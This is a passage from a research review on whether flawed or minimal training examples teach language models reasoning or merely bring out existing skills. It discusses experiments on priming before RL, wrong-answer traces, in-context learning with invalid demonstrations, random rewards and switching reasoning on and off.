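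Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the sampling argument more directly in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*. They used problems from atmospheric and environmental science in which a changed condition makes the familiar formula invalid. They sampled two models many times before training, then ran RL with eight attempts per problem. Qwen3-8B never found the right answer for 14 of 70 physical mechanisms in 1,280 attempts, and it still hadn't learned 13 of those 14 after RL. Across both models, RL taught 3 of the 19 mechanisms that a model had never solved, 6 of the 32 with a starting success rate below 0.5%, and all 10 with a starting rate above 10%.

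Some of the rare early successes were also flukes. When Ran and colleagues reran the programs that had given correct answers, this time with new numbers, only about half were still right. SFT on a few worked examples, followed by RL, raised accuracy by 61 percentage points, but those examples contained the formula the models lacked, a piece of content that form alone could hardly have supplied.

RL can still sometimes work when a model's measured pass rate starts at zero. *PRISM* (2026) reports that a Granite model with 8 billion parameters gradually learned to solve programming problems on which its pass rate before RL had been zero. A model with a measured pass rate of zero may still have a small chance of success, and practice on easier problems can make a first success on a harder one more likely.

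### Giving Llama the habits that Qwen already had

Gandhi and colleagues began by comparing two base models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both were poor at Countdown before training, but after identical RL, Qwen solved about 60% of puzzles and Llama about 30%. Around the 30th training step, Qwen's answers grew much longer and more accurate, while Llama's showed no such change.

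The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to count the four reasoning behaviours in each model's output. Even before RL, Qwen used all four more often than Llama did. It also used them more than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times its size and rarely backtracked. Qwen improved as it began to verify and backtrack more. Late in training, it stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked, so a count of explicit checks can understate how much checking a model does.

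This is only a correlation, because Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways. To test for a cause, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that used specified behaviours. One set of solutions used all four behaviours, another used only backtracking, and three more each combined backtracking with one other behaviour. Each set had 1,000 examples, and the models made five passes through a set before RL. After this priming, Llama improved about as much during RL as Qwen had, or more.

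To check whether longer answers alone had caused the improvement, the researchers primed Llama, in separate conditions, with empty reasoning traces and with meaningless filler as long as the all-behaviour traces. Llama then reached 30 to 35%, about the same as without priming. Empty traces harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had used before.

To test the effect of wrong content, Gandhi and colleagues made a version of the all-behaviour set in which every solution ended in a wrong answer. After RL, Llama did as well with this version as with the ordinary set, and they call the performance "identical". The ordinary set also contained errors, because Claude had often failed to solve the puzzles when told to use particular behaviours.

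Like other wrong-answer traces, a failed Countdown solution can contain many correct sums and checks. The experiment therefore shows that priming can work without successful solutions, but not that a model can learn to verify from checks that are themselves wrong. Every behavioural set included backtracking, so the results cannot show whether subgoals or backward chaining would help without it.

The filler controls are also limited because they contained no reasoning about the puzzle, so they lacked content as well as behaviours. A pretraining experiment comes closer to separating the two. Gandhi and colleagues searched mathematical web documents for the four behaviours, which were uncommon, and collected one set of documents with them and another with almost none. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite both sets as questions with worked answers, each set totalling 8.3 million tokens. Llama matched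 Qwen on Countdown after further pretraining on the behaviour-rich set and the usual RL, but improved only a little when pretrained on the other set.

Both sets contained mathematics in the same layout, and the same model had rewritten both, so neither extra mathematics nor imitation of Qwen's style easily explains the difference. This is better evidence that behaviours matter than the priming test provides, and it does not depend on Countdown examples. The comparison does not test the effect of wrong content, because the documents had not been deliberately corrupted.

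Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, extended the comparison to eight kinds of puzzle. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RL, sorted the copies' attempts into correct and incorrect, and used each group to prime the original model. On most of the puzzles, incorrect attempts had about the same effect on later RL as correct ones. Swapping traces between problems made RL very ineffective, which suggests that a failed attempt is useful partly because it addresses the right problem. However, *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that priming with incorrect solutions led to lower scores than RL alone on all six of its tests.

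Cai and colleagues also varied the amount of backtracking. Programs generated example solutions with a chosen number of dead ends, each followed by a return to the correct path. On Countdown, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 38.9% after RL when the examples had no dead ends, 69.7% with one and 32.4% with three. On a simple pattern puzzle, it did best with none.

Sudoku shows the sampling problem most plainly. The untrained model solved no puzzles, and under RL alone its reward stayed at 0.1, the amount given for using the right layout. Priming with five dead ends per example raised its score to 28.9%. But it scored 0% with one or ten dead ends, so such training is evidently unstable, and the best number for one model may not suit another.

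These results fit the expression q(1 − q)(a − b), because backtracking helped only where the task rewarded it. When Gandhi and colleagues primed a model with all four behaviours, RL strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Each of the two weakened behaviours persisted through RL when the priming set paired it with backtracking alone.

The behaviours that RL selects for its training task may not suit the next one. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a model learned to backtrack through SFT on puzzles and was then trained with RL on puzzles. On hard competition mathematics, RL cut its backtracking by 80%, from 0.41 to 0.08 instances per trace. Its pass@32 still rose from 23% to 29%, but it reached 36% when a bonus for novel approaches preserved the exploratory behaviours.

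### Building the habits from a model's own attempts

Claude is a far stronger model than the ones Gandhi and colleagues primed, so its examples may have taught them more than behaviours. In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) removed the stronger teacher by rearranging the student model's own writing into traces that demonstrate checking and retrying.

The student attempts each question 64 times, using four prompts that encourage different approaches. It then writes four short reflections on each attempt, each ending with a verdict of correct or incorrect. The researchers keep only the reflections with the right verdict. They build each trace by joining several attempts with their reflections, mostly in random order, and putting a correct attempt last. Stock phrases such as "But wait, let me think about it again" connect the pieces, and special markers show where each attempt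 and reflection begins and ends.

The resulting traces are patchworks in which the model may solve a puzzle, confirm the answer and then needlessly solve it again. Sprague and colleagues use SFT on these traces to give RL a better starting point, and do not expect SFT itself to improve accuracy.

In the main experiment, the students trained only on three-number Countdown puzzles, first with SFT and then with RL. The table shows how Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did on puzzles with four to six numbers and on unfamiliar tasks, including word games, multiplication, common-sense questions and GSM8K.

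| Priming | Harder Countdown before RL (%) | Harder Countdown after RL (%) | Unfamiliar tasks before RL (%) | Unfamiliar tasks after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 15.8 | 26.9 | 27.0 |
| The student's own correct solutions | 2.6 | 9.7 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| Traces from DeepSeek's R1 | 11.7 | 21.2 | 28.6 | 32.6 |
| SkillFactory traces | 2.8 | 25.1 | 25.9 | 31.9 |

Before RL, the SkillFactory student was barely better than the untrained model at harder Countdown problems and far worse than the student distilled from R1, a strong reasoning model. After RL, it outperformed both. Priming with the student's own correct solutions, without retrying or reflection, worked worse than no priming, so correct content alone didn't help here.

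The advantage on Countdown came from the easier puzzles. With four numbers, the SkillFactory student solved 42.1% of puzzles after RL, compared with 18.7% for the model trained with RL alone. With six numbers, both solved about 14%.

Larger students also did better on harder Countdown with SkillFactory priming than with RL alone. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 37.0% with priming and 25.7% with RL alone, and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model reached 65.3% and 51.1%, respectively. On unfamiliar tasks, the larger Qwen model fell from 54.8% to 32.9% after RL alone but finished at 54.1% with SkillFactory priming, so the priming preserved its existing abilities without adding to them. With R1 traces, the same model reached 70.1%, which suggests that a strong teacher's content helps considerably outside the training task.

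SkillFactory carefully filters the content of its traces, although it is sometimes grouped with the experiments on wrong examples. Every reflection's verdict is correct, every trace ends in a correct attempt, and correct attempts always outnumber wrong ones. The traces were clumsily assembled, but the student models still learned from them.

In one of the paper's control experiments, Sprague and colleagues relaxed the filtering by no longer placing a correct attempt last or ensuring that most attempts were correct. After RL, accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was 24.1%, compared with 32.0% for the full method and 28.7% for the untrained model in the same comparison. Removing the reflections gave 23.3%, so by this measure relaxing the filtering reduced accuracy about as much as removing the reflections.

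On Countdown with four numbers, the student trained on unordered traces proposed an average of 10.65 answers per puzzle, while the SkillFactory student proposed 2.34. Their results may differ because the SkillFactory traces always end on a correct attempt, which teaches a model when to stop as well as how to retry. The unordered traces had the same kinds of step and the same markers but lacked this link between success and stopping. The link depends on which attempts are correct, whether one calls it structure or content.

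### Eight wrong sums and a strict checker

In November 2026 Misra and colleagues tested the two-stage view much more harshly, using GSM8K and OLMo-2-1B, an open base model with one billion parameters. Before any further training, the model solved 22% of the problems on a single try. The researchers built 360 corrupted training sets by combining their six types of error with two positions for the error, three pairings of trace and answer, and ten levels of corruption from 10% to 100%. The original solutions made a 361st set. They trained a model on each set and then ran RL on GSM8K problems with the correct answers.

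The main scores are pass@2, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts is correct. After supervised fine-tuning, accuracy fell steadily as the share of corrupted examples rose, from 43.61% when no examples were corrupted to an average of 13.80% when all of them were. After reinforcement learning, accuracy was about 60% at every level of corruption. The lowest-scoring model trained on corrupted examples finished only 1.83 points below the model trained on the original solutions.

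The recovery is striking, but part of it may have been easy. After SFT, the model trained on the worst set had an accuracy of 0.04%, 43.57 points below the model trained on the original solutions. At that rate, fewer than one in 300 groups of eight samples would contain a success, so by the sampling argument RL should have struggled.

The training sets that paired correct working with a wrong final answer did the most damage on average, and they suggest a likely explanation. A model trained on them could have worked a problem out correctly and then written a different number at the end. RL would then only need to teach it to copy its own result into the final answer, because its reasoning would already be intact.

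Examples with wrong working and a wrong answer did the next most damage, and recovery from them is better evidence for the two-stage view. Even in that case, RL could build on arithmetic the model had learned in pretraining. Misra and colleagues also continued RL until scores stopped rising, so their final figures would not show whether bad examples had slowed the recovery.

The most surprising result came from the form-only traces, each a single sum in the required layout. The table gives pass@2 after RL.

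| Examples before RL | Accuracy after RL (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00 |
| All usable GSM8K solutions, uncorrupted | 60.71 |
| Eight form-only traces with correct sums | 60.93 |
| Eight form-only traces with incorrect sums | 69.30 |

Priming with eight incorrect sums thus led to a final score twice as high as no priming, and almost 9 points higher than priming with thousands of ordinary correct solutions. The score was also more than 8 points higher than with eight correct sums. There is no plausible reason for wrong sums to work better, so this gap between nearly identical starting points probably reflects chance in the choice of examples or in training. The advantage over ordinary solutions is more reliable because it also appeared with larger form-only sets, up to 256 examples, whether the sums were right or wrong.

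The eight examples contain no multi-step reasoning, so layout is the obvious candidate for what they contributed. The checker accepted an answer only in an exact form, after four hash signs, and the model that went straight to RL wrote poorly formatted traces. If the RL reward followed the same rule, a correct answer in the wrong place would have earned no reward during training either.

Results with more attempts per problem support this reading. On a single try, form-only priming led RL alone by 39 points. With 32 tries, RL alone solved 80.1% of problems, and no other method beat it by 10 points or more.

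Layout could produce such a pattern. For example, a model might work out a problem correctly in 60% of attempts but use the required layout in only 40%. If the two are independent, 24% of single attempts pass the checker, while the chance that at least one of 32 passes is above 99.9%. But a model with perfect layout and unreliable reasoning could produce the same figures, so pass@k alone cannot show whether layout or reasoning caused the failures. Rescoring the answers with a checker that accepts any layout would show which it was.

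On this account, the experiment is a good demonstration of the sampling argument, because the layout has to appear before RL can reward it. It is weaker evidence that RL can find a way of reasoning that the examples don't show, since most GSM8K problems need only a few sequential steps and no search. Countdown does need search, and there Llama got almost no benefit from Gandhi and colleagues' empty traces, which also showed a layout and no reasoning.

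### Why the score before RL can mislead

Misra and colleagues found no correlation between a model's accuracy after SFT and its accuracy after RL. They conclude that developers could be less strict about filtering errors from priming data. But a correlation near zero was almost inevitable in their experiment, because nearly all the models primed with GSM8K solutions finished RL with about the same score, leaving little variation for SFT accuracy to predict.

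Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, studied the same relationship on a larger scale. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. Scores before and after RL had rank correlations between 0.69 and 0.78, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order both times. But the best model before RL was often not the best afterwards.

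Repetition was one cause. Compared with two passes through a set of examples, eight passes gave higher scores after SFT but visibly lower scores after RL. Training on only the shortest examples also raised the early score quickly and led to a worse final result. *POPE* (2026) describes a similar problem with human-written solutions, which the model memorises after several passes, so that its attempts vary too little for RL to explore. By the sampling argument, a model whose attempts are all alike will tend to produce groups of eight successes or eight failures, which are useless for RL. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) puts the share of such groups at 85% at the worst point of training.

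This could explain why eight trivial sums prepared OLMo better than thousands of full solutions. Misra and colleagues likewise suggest that four passes through the GSM8K solutions may have tied the model to one style of working, while eight short examples left its attempts varied. Their comparison changes both the number and the kind of examples. Priming a model with eight ordinary GSM8K solutions would show which mattered.

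Kang and colleagues found that pass@64, measured after SFT and before RL, predicted the final score much better. Its rank correlation with that score was between 0.92 and 0.98. We would expect this from the sampling argument, since RL can reinforce only the successes a model can produce. But pass@64 counts correct answers regardless of how the model reaches them. Examples can raise it by making a useful behaviour more common, fixing the layout or supplying a missing formula, and their content has to be right only when they supply a formula.

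## The case that examples bring out a skill the model already has

The elicitation view attributes less to examples than either of the explanations above. A language model has seen a great deal of worked mathematics in pretraining, so it can already continue a question with a careful solution, a bare answer or another question. On this view, examples only make one of these continuations more likely. A solution with a wrong sum can do this about as well as a correct one, because both are recognisably worked solutions.

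If examples bring out a skill the model already has, a few should be enough, and errors in them should do little harm as long as the task stays recognisable. A model without the skill should gain almost nothing. The finding that students gained as much from problems they could already solve fits this view, but the main support for it comes from older experiments that involved no training on the examples.

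### Wrong labels and invalid steps in prompts

A user can put a few solved examples in a prompt, add a new question, and let the model continue the pattern with its parameters unchanged. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the answers in such examples have to be right. They used six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters and 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, such as whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. Each prompt normally held 16 examples. Replacing the correct answers with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

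When a question has two possible answers, a random answer is right half the time, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every answer was wrong. In three of the four combinations of model and task they describe, the model kept between 92% and 100% of the improvement that correct examples gave. In the fourth, performance dropped by nearly 10% but was still better than with no examples.

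Other changes to the examples hurt performance more. Replacing the example questions with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Using random English words as the answers lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the answer itself. Listing questions without answers, or answers without questions, was about as bad as giving no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples show the model what the texts look like, which answers are possible and how to lay them out, while the link between a text and its answer comes from pretraining. They inferred that examples in a prompt may not help with a task if the model has not already learned that link.

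Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, extended the test to reasoning. In one of their example problems, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, and the task is to find how many are left after they eat 35. The valid version adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version also reaches the correct answer, but its steps don't justify it. It subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts 6, a number with no basis in the problem, to get 39.

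The researchers put examples of each kind in prompts for text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, and tested it on 800 GSM8K problems. They also made versions in which the steps were valid but out of order, or had nothing to do with the question. The retained gain for each version here is relative to a prompt whose examples contain only answers.

| Reasoning in the prompt's examples | Accuracy (%) | Retained gain |
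|---|---|---|
| None, answers only | 15.4 | 0% |
| Valid | 48.5 | 100% |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 73% |
| Out of order | 23.1 | 23% |
| Irrelevant to the question | 11.0 | −13% |

Wang and colleagues say that invalid steps achieve 80 to 90% of normal performance, based on the ratio of the two final scores. The share of the gain retained, 73%, is lower but still most of the benefit. It was 76% on a set of 125 factual questions that each require combining several facts.

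The best evidence for elicitation is that when the model reached the right answer after seeing invalid examples, its own steps were almost always valid. It had not copied the examples' reasoning, so it must have learned valid reasoning elsewhere, probably in pretraining. Google's Flan-PaLM had already been trained on worked examples of both tasks, and its performance barely changed when the examples were altered, even when their steps were made irrelevant.

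Text-davinci-002 also did worse when its examples contained irrelevant steps than when they contained no steps, and in 15 of the 20 answers that the researchers read, it had written about something other than the question. An elicitation theorist can reply that these examples signalled a different task, which was to write unrelated working. But then examples also signal how the steps should relate to the question, so they do much more than tell the model to reason.

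Critics objected that such findings came from a few fairly easy tasks. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) responded by using BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. They wrote three illogical examples per task, again with correct final answers. One example included the claim that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, today must be 11/12/2018. On average, the illogical examples worked nearly as well as logical ones and better than answers alone. The researchers also found that at least three of the published prompts they had started from already contained mistakes, including one that gave the product of −61 and −3 as 123.

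This test was broader, but Schaeffer and colleagues could afford to run it on only one model, OpenAI's Codex, and the ranking of the three kinds of prompt varied from task to task. Their examples were also less illogical than the paper's description of them as "completely illogical reasoning". The example for Boolean expressions contains a false rule about double negatives, but it still simplifies the expression from the inside out, which is the right procedure.

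### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two things that a model might do with examples. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task and applying what pretraining taught about it. Task learning means picking up a new rule that connects questions to answers. If only recognition is at work, it should make no difference which answer goes with which question:

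p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Here x is the new question, y its answer, and the xᵢ and yᵢ are the example questions and answers. The left side keeps them in pairs, while the right side has them only as two separate collections.

To isolate recognition, the researchers gave the examples random answers. To isolate learning, they replaced the answers with arbitrary symbols, so that "positive" might become 1 and "negative" 0, and changed the assignment for each prompt. A model could not have learned these assignments in pretraining.

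Across 16 sets of questions and three model families, recognition worked even in the smallest models (350 million parameters) and hardly improved with size or more examples. Learning was poor in small models and improved with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and a 66-billion-parameter model did as well with arbitrary symbols as with the normal answers. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models in which they compete more are worse at using examples.

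In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested whether models use examples to recognize a task they already know or to learn a new rule. They reversed every answer in the prompt, so that each positive review was marked negative. Small models mostly ignored the reversal. The accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it had largely adopted the reversed rule. Its accuracy would have been about 10% if it had followed that rule perfectly.

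Training a model to follow instructions weakened this effect. With reversed answers, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, while that of the instruction-trained versions never fell clearly below guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on examples whose answers are arbitrary symbols restored the ability to follow reversed answers, even though the training included none.

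More recent work on small models agrees with the earlier results. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that these models matched reversed answers about half the time on two sets of film reviews, as guessing would. It also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this result is uninformative because the rate counts predictions that match both the true answer and the reversed one, which no prediction can do.

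These findings limit what we can conclude from tests with random answers. A large model follows the rule in reversed answers, but random answers contain no consistent rule, so the model can use only what it had already learned. The errors in most wrong-answer traces are scattered, like random answers, so a student model that performs well despite them may still be using the content of its examples.

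Prompting is also an imperfect guide to training. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, whereas training on thousands of traces can change them enough to add a new skill. Pan and colleagues concede that, even in prompting, what looks like learning a new rule might be an advanced kind of recognition, in which the model matches the pattern to a concept from pretraining.

### How little information training needs to add

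The best-known statement of the elicitation view for training is the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. They trained a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and generally preferred them to those of Alpaca, a similar model trained on 52 times as many examples.

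Most of the test prompts asked for things like advice or stories, where style matters a lot. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) repeated the training with Llama-3-8B and tested the model on mathematics. It solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems after training on the 1,000 LIMA examples and 46.5% after training on 1,000 GSM8K examples. GPT-4o, acting as judge, nevertheless chose the LIMA model's answers to these problems 84.4% of the time and the more accurate model's answers 0.24% of the time.

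The same researchers sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling through all 7,500. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. But the later examples may have either taught new reasoning or made existing reasoning more reliable, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both.

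Part of the difficulty is that nobody had said what it means for a model to have an ability already. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition based on the length of computer programs. Let θ be a pretrained model, T a task and δ a target score. The complexity of the task given the model is

C(T at δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that can use θ and scores at least δ on T

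If a short program is enough to adapt a model to a task, most of the information needed for the task must already be in the model. The program may contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or parameter changes, so all these methods can be measured in bits.

Some of the programs they found were very short. On GSM8K, the three pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. About 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. They got at most 1.1% from an Olmo3-7B with random parameters, compared with 67.6% after pretraining.

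Under this definition, Raghavendra and colleagues' finding no longer contradicts the hypothesis. A moderate score may need a few hundred bytes and a high one many megabytes, so whether the model already has this skill depends on how well it has to perform. The definition also makes it less surprising that eight trivial sums could prepare a model for RL. Misra and colleagues connect their result to the hypothesis and suggest that larger models may need even less guidance, but they did not test this.

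The measure counts the length of the finished program but not the effort of finding it. If researchers try many sets of examples and keep the best, their choice adds information that the measure leaves out. The method also gives only upper limits, since a shorter program may exist that nobody has found.

### Ten examples with damaged content

A direct way to test this for SFT is to train a model on very few examples with damaged content. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Emperor's New Reasoning* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics. For each experiment, they took ten solutions written by the instruction-trained version of the model, damaged them in different ways, and trained the base model on them for 20 passes. The table gives the average over five mathematics tests.

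| Ten training examples | Accuracy (%) | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.8 | 0% |
| Correct solutions | 64.0 | 100% |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 | 94% |
| Steps shuffled | 52.4 | 56% |
| Garbled characters | 51.6 | 53% |
| Steps that do not match the answer | 46.7 | 34% |
| Answers only | 8.3 | −112% |

Ten correct examples raised the model's average by 26 points, though so few can hardly teach it much mathematics. Five different random choices of examples gave nearly the same result, so the gain did not come from a lucky selection. More data did not help much. In a separate run, going from 2 to 10 examples per source raised the average from 62.4% to 65.3%, and no larger number up to 2,500 did better.

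Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to imitate the format of a solution rather than to reason. The top rows of the table support them, but the middle rows show that the content of the ten examples mattered, even if the correctness of their answers did not. Garbling the text removed nearly half the gain, and mismatching the steps removed two thirds. With so few examples, random damage is unlikely to average out, so the students may have learned some of it.

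The starting score is also uncertain. The untrained model scored 21.6% on a set of college mathematics problems in the main comparison, but 37.5% on the same set in another comparison in the same paper. If the higher figure is right, the garbled and shuffled examples lowered the model's score on that test by about 9 and 16 points respectively. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (a 2025 paper on reinforcement learning) notes that the baseline scores of Qwen-Math models can shift a good deal with the wording of the prompt. A model whose score depends so much on presentation could gain a lot from any example that stabilises its answers.

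Other models responded very differently to ten correct solutions from the same source. The averages here cover six tests.

| Model | Untrained (%) | After ten examples (%) | Developer's instruction-trained version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.1 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5 | 57.3 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4 | 53.0 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.3 | 50.3 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 | 11.2 | 38.9 |
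| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 9.9 | 10.2 | 37.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 | 3.9 | 15.8 |

Yang and colleagues think the weaker models lacked the ability to use the format, which is what the elicitation view predicts. But on four of the six tests, DeepSeek-Math-7B had the same score to the last decimal before and after training. That is unlikely if the training had changed its answers much, so the ten examples may have had too little effect on it. A different learning rate or a few hundred examples would show whether the skill was missing or the training was too weak.

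Results from prompting also count against a simple version of this view. Putting two worked examples in the prompt of Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered its GSM8K score from 57.7% to 28.1%, although it raised its score on an Olympiad test from 16.6% to 29.8%. If examples only bring out a skill the model already has, it is not obvious why they would do so reliably in training but inconsistently in a prompt.

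### Rewards that carry no information

RL offers a more extreme test, because researchers can remove all information about correctness from the reward. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that rewarding wrong answers also led to large gains. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

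In theory, random rewards should do nothing on average. If the reward R has no connection with the attempt y, the average gradient is

E[ R ∇ log p_θ(y | x) ] = E[R] · E[ ∇ log p_θ(y | x) ] = 0

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total. Something other than the reward must therefore have given the training a direction.

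Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that stops an update from pushing a token further once its probability has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 1.08, so clipping never stops an upward push on it but can stop a downward push at 0.72. Random pushes in both directions then no longer cancel out, and tokens that were already likely tend to become more so. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a code-like style, and on this account clipping made that style more common.

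*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains, and on AIME 2025 the improvement from random rewards largely vanished. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* likewise proposes that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

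If that is right, random rewards bring out the model's memory of the answers rather than a reasoning skill. Memorization could also explain some results outside RL, because many of the experiments on flawed traces used Qwen2.5 student models and tests older than the models. It cannot explain all of them, because Countdown puzzles come from a generator, and Yu and colleagues saw the same gain from wrong-answer traces as from correct ones on an exam held after their student models' release.

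Contamination does not fully explain the results with random rewards either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports using training questions from sources not listed for Qwen2.5-Math, though test questions could still have leaked. It also questions the clipping account, arguing that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. *Checking the Checkers* describes the dispute as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

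One version of the experiment removed the questions too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin tosses. When the random tokens followed an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, the model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different with the random tokens alone. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, so the effect is not limited to Alibaba's models.

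This training contained no mathematical problems, solutions or information about correctness, so it is hard to see how it could have taught the model mathematics. The instruction did ask for the final answer in a fixed format, so some of the rise may come from better formatting. That would still be elicitation, but of a more modest skill than a way of reasoning.

### Turning reasoning on and off

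If a base model already has the behaviours of a reasoning model, it should be possible to switch them on without training it. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They identified recurring kinds of reasoning step in models trained to reason. For each kind, they found a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes that kind of step more likely when added to a model's internal activations. They then added these vectors to base models at selected points while the models worked on problems from GSM8K and MATH-500.

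In the best case, this closed 91% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model while steering only 12% of the tokens. The base model's parameters didn't change, so it must have been able to carry out the steps already. But the reasoning model's activations determined when to apply each vector, and knowing when to backtrack or check is a large part of the skill, as shown by the students that wrote "Wait" with nothing to reconsider. The experiment supports the view that a base model already has the individual moves, but it doesn't show whether a model has to learn when to use them.

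Reasoning is also easy to switch off. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small models that normally write a reasoning trace between two markers before they answer. The training data consisted of chemistry questions whose target responses had an explanation and an answer but no such trace. Every 100 training steps, the researchers measured accuracy and the share of responses that contained a complete, non-empty trace.

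On chemistry, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing valid traces altogether, while their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. The change also spread to mathematics, which was not in the training set. With its default format, Qwen3-8B ended up writing valid traces on only 60% of GSM8K problems, and its overall accuracy was 80%. It was right on 98% of the problems where it wrote a valid trace, which implies an accuracy of about 53% on the rest.

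The cause can be a single token. In one format, the training text had an opening marker followed immediately by a closing marker, so SFT made the model more likely to close the trace without writing anything in it. When Twist and colleagues excluded the empty trace from the loss, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B kept most of their traces on mathematics and programming. The format also mattered for other models. Llama-R1-8B kept valid traces on all GSM8K problems after training with empty traces, but on only 58% after training with no markers.

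After a little ordinary fine-tuning, the models wrote fewer reasoning traces, but the traces they still wrote were highly accurate. This suggests that they lost the habit of starting a trace and not the ability to reason well in one, so the loss doesn't show that their original training in reasoning was shallow. However, the models may have kept writing traces mainly on easier problems, which would also explain the high accuracy. The test also looked only for traces between markers, so it would count a model that moved its reasoning into the visible explanation as having lost the habit.

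How easily a skill can be removed doesn't show how it arose. A small update can suppress an ability whether it took enormous training to acquire or a few examples to bring out. The experiment is evidence that the decision to reason is separate from the ability to reason, and that the decision is easy to change in either direction. Elicitation requires both to be true, but other explanations are also consistent with them.

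### Telling a rare skill from an absent one

A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, including a perfect solution to a problem it has never solved. In that sense the model already has every skill, and the view that examples bring out an existing skill cannot be wrong. The view can be tested only with a limit on how rarely a model can show a skill and still count as having it.

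Experiments can't easily establish that limit. If a model backtracks sensibly once in a million attempts, a researcher would have to read about 700,000 attempts to have an even chance of seeing it happen, so for practical purposes the model can't backtrack. If a thousand examples then make it backtrack in half its attempts, researchers can say either that the examples brought out a latent skill or that they taught a new one, and they will predict the same scores either way. Llama's progress on Countdown after priming can be explained in both ways.

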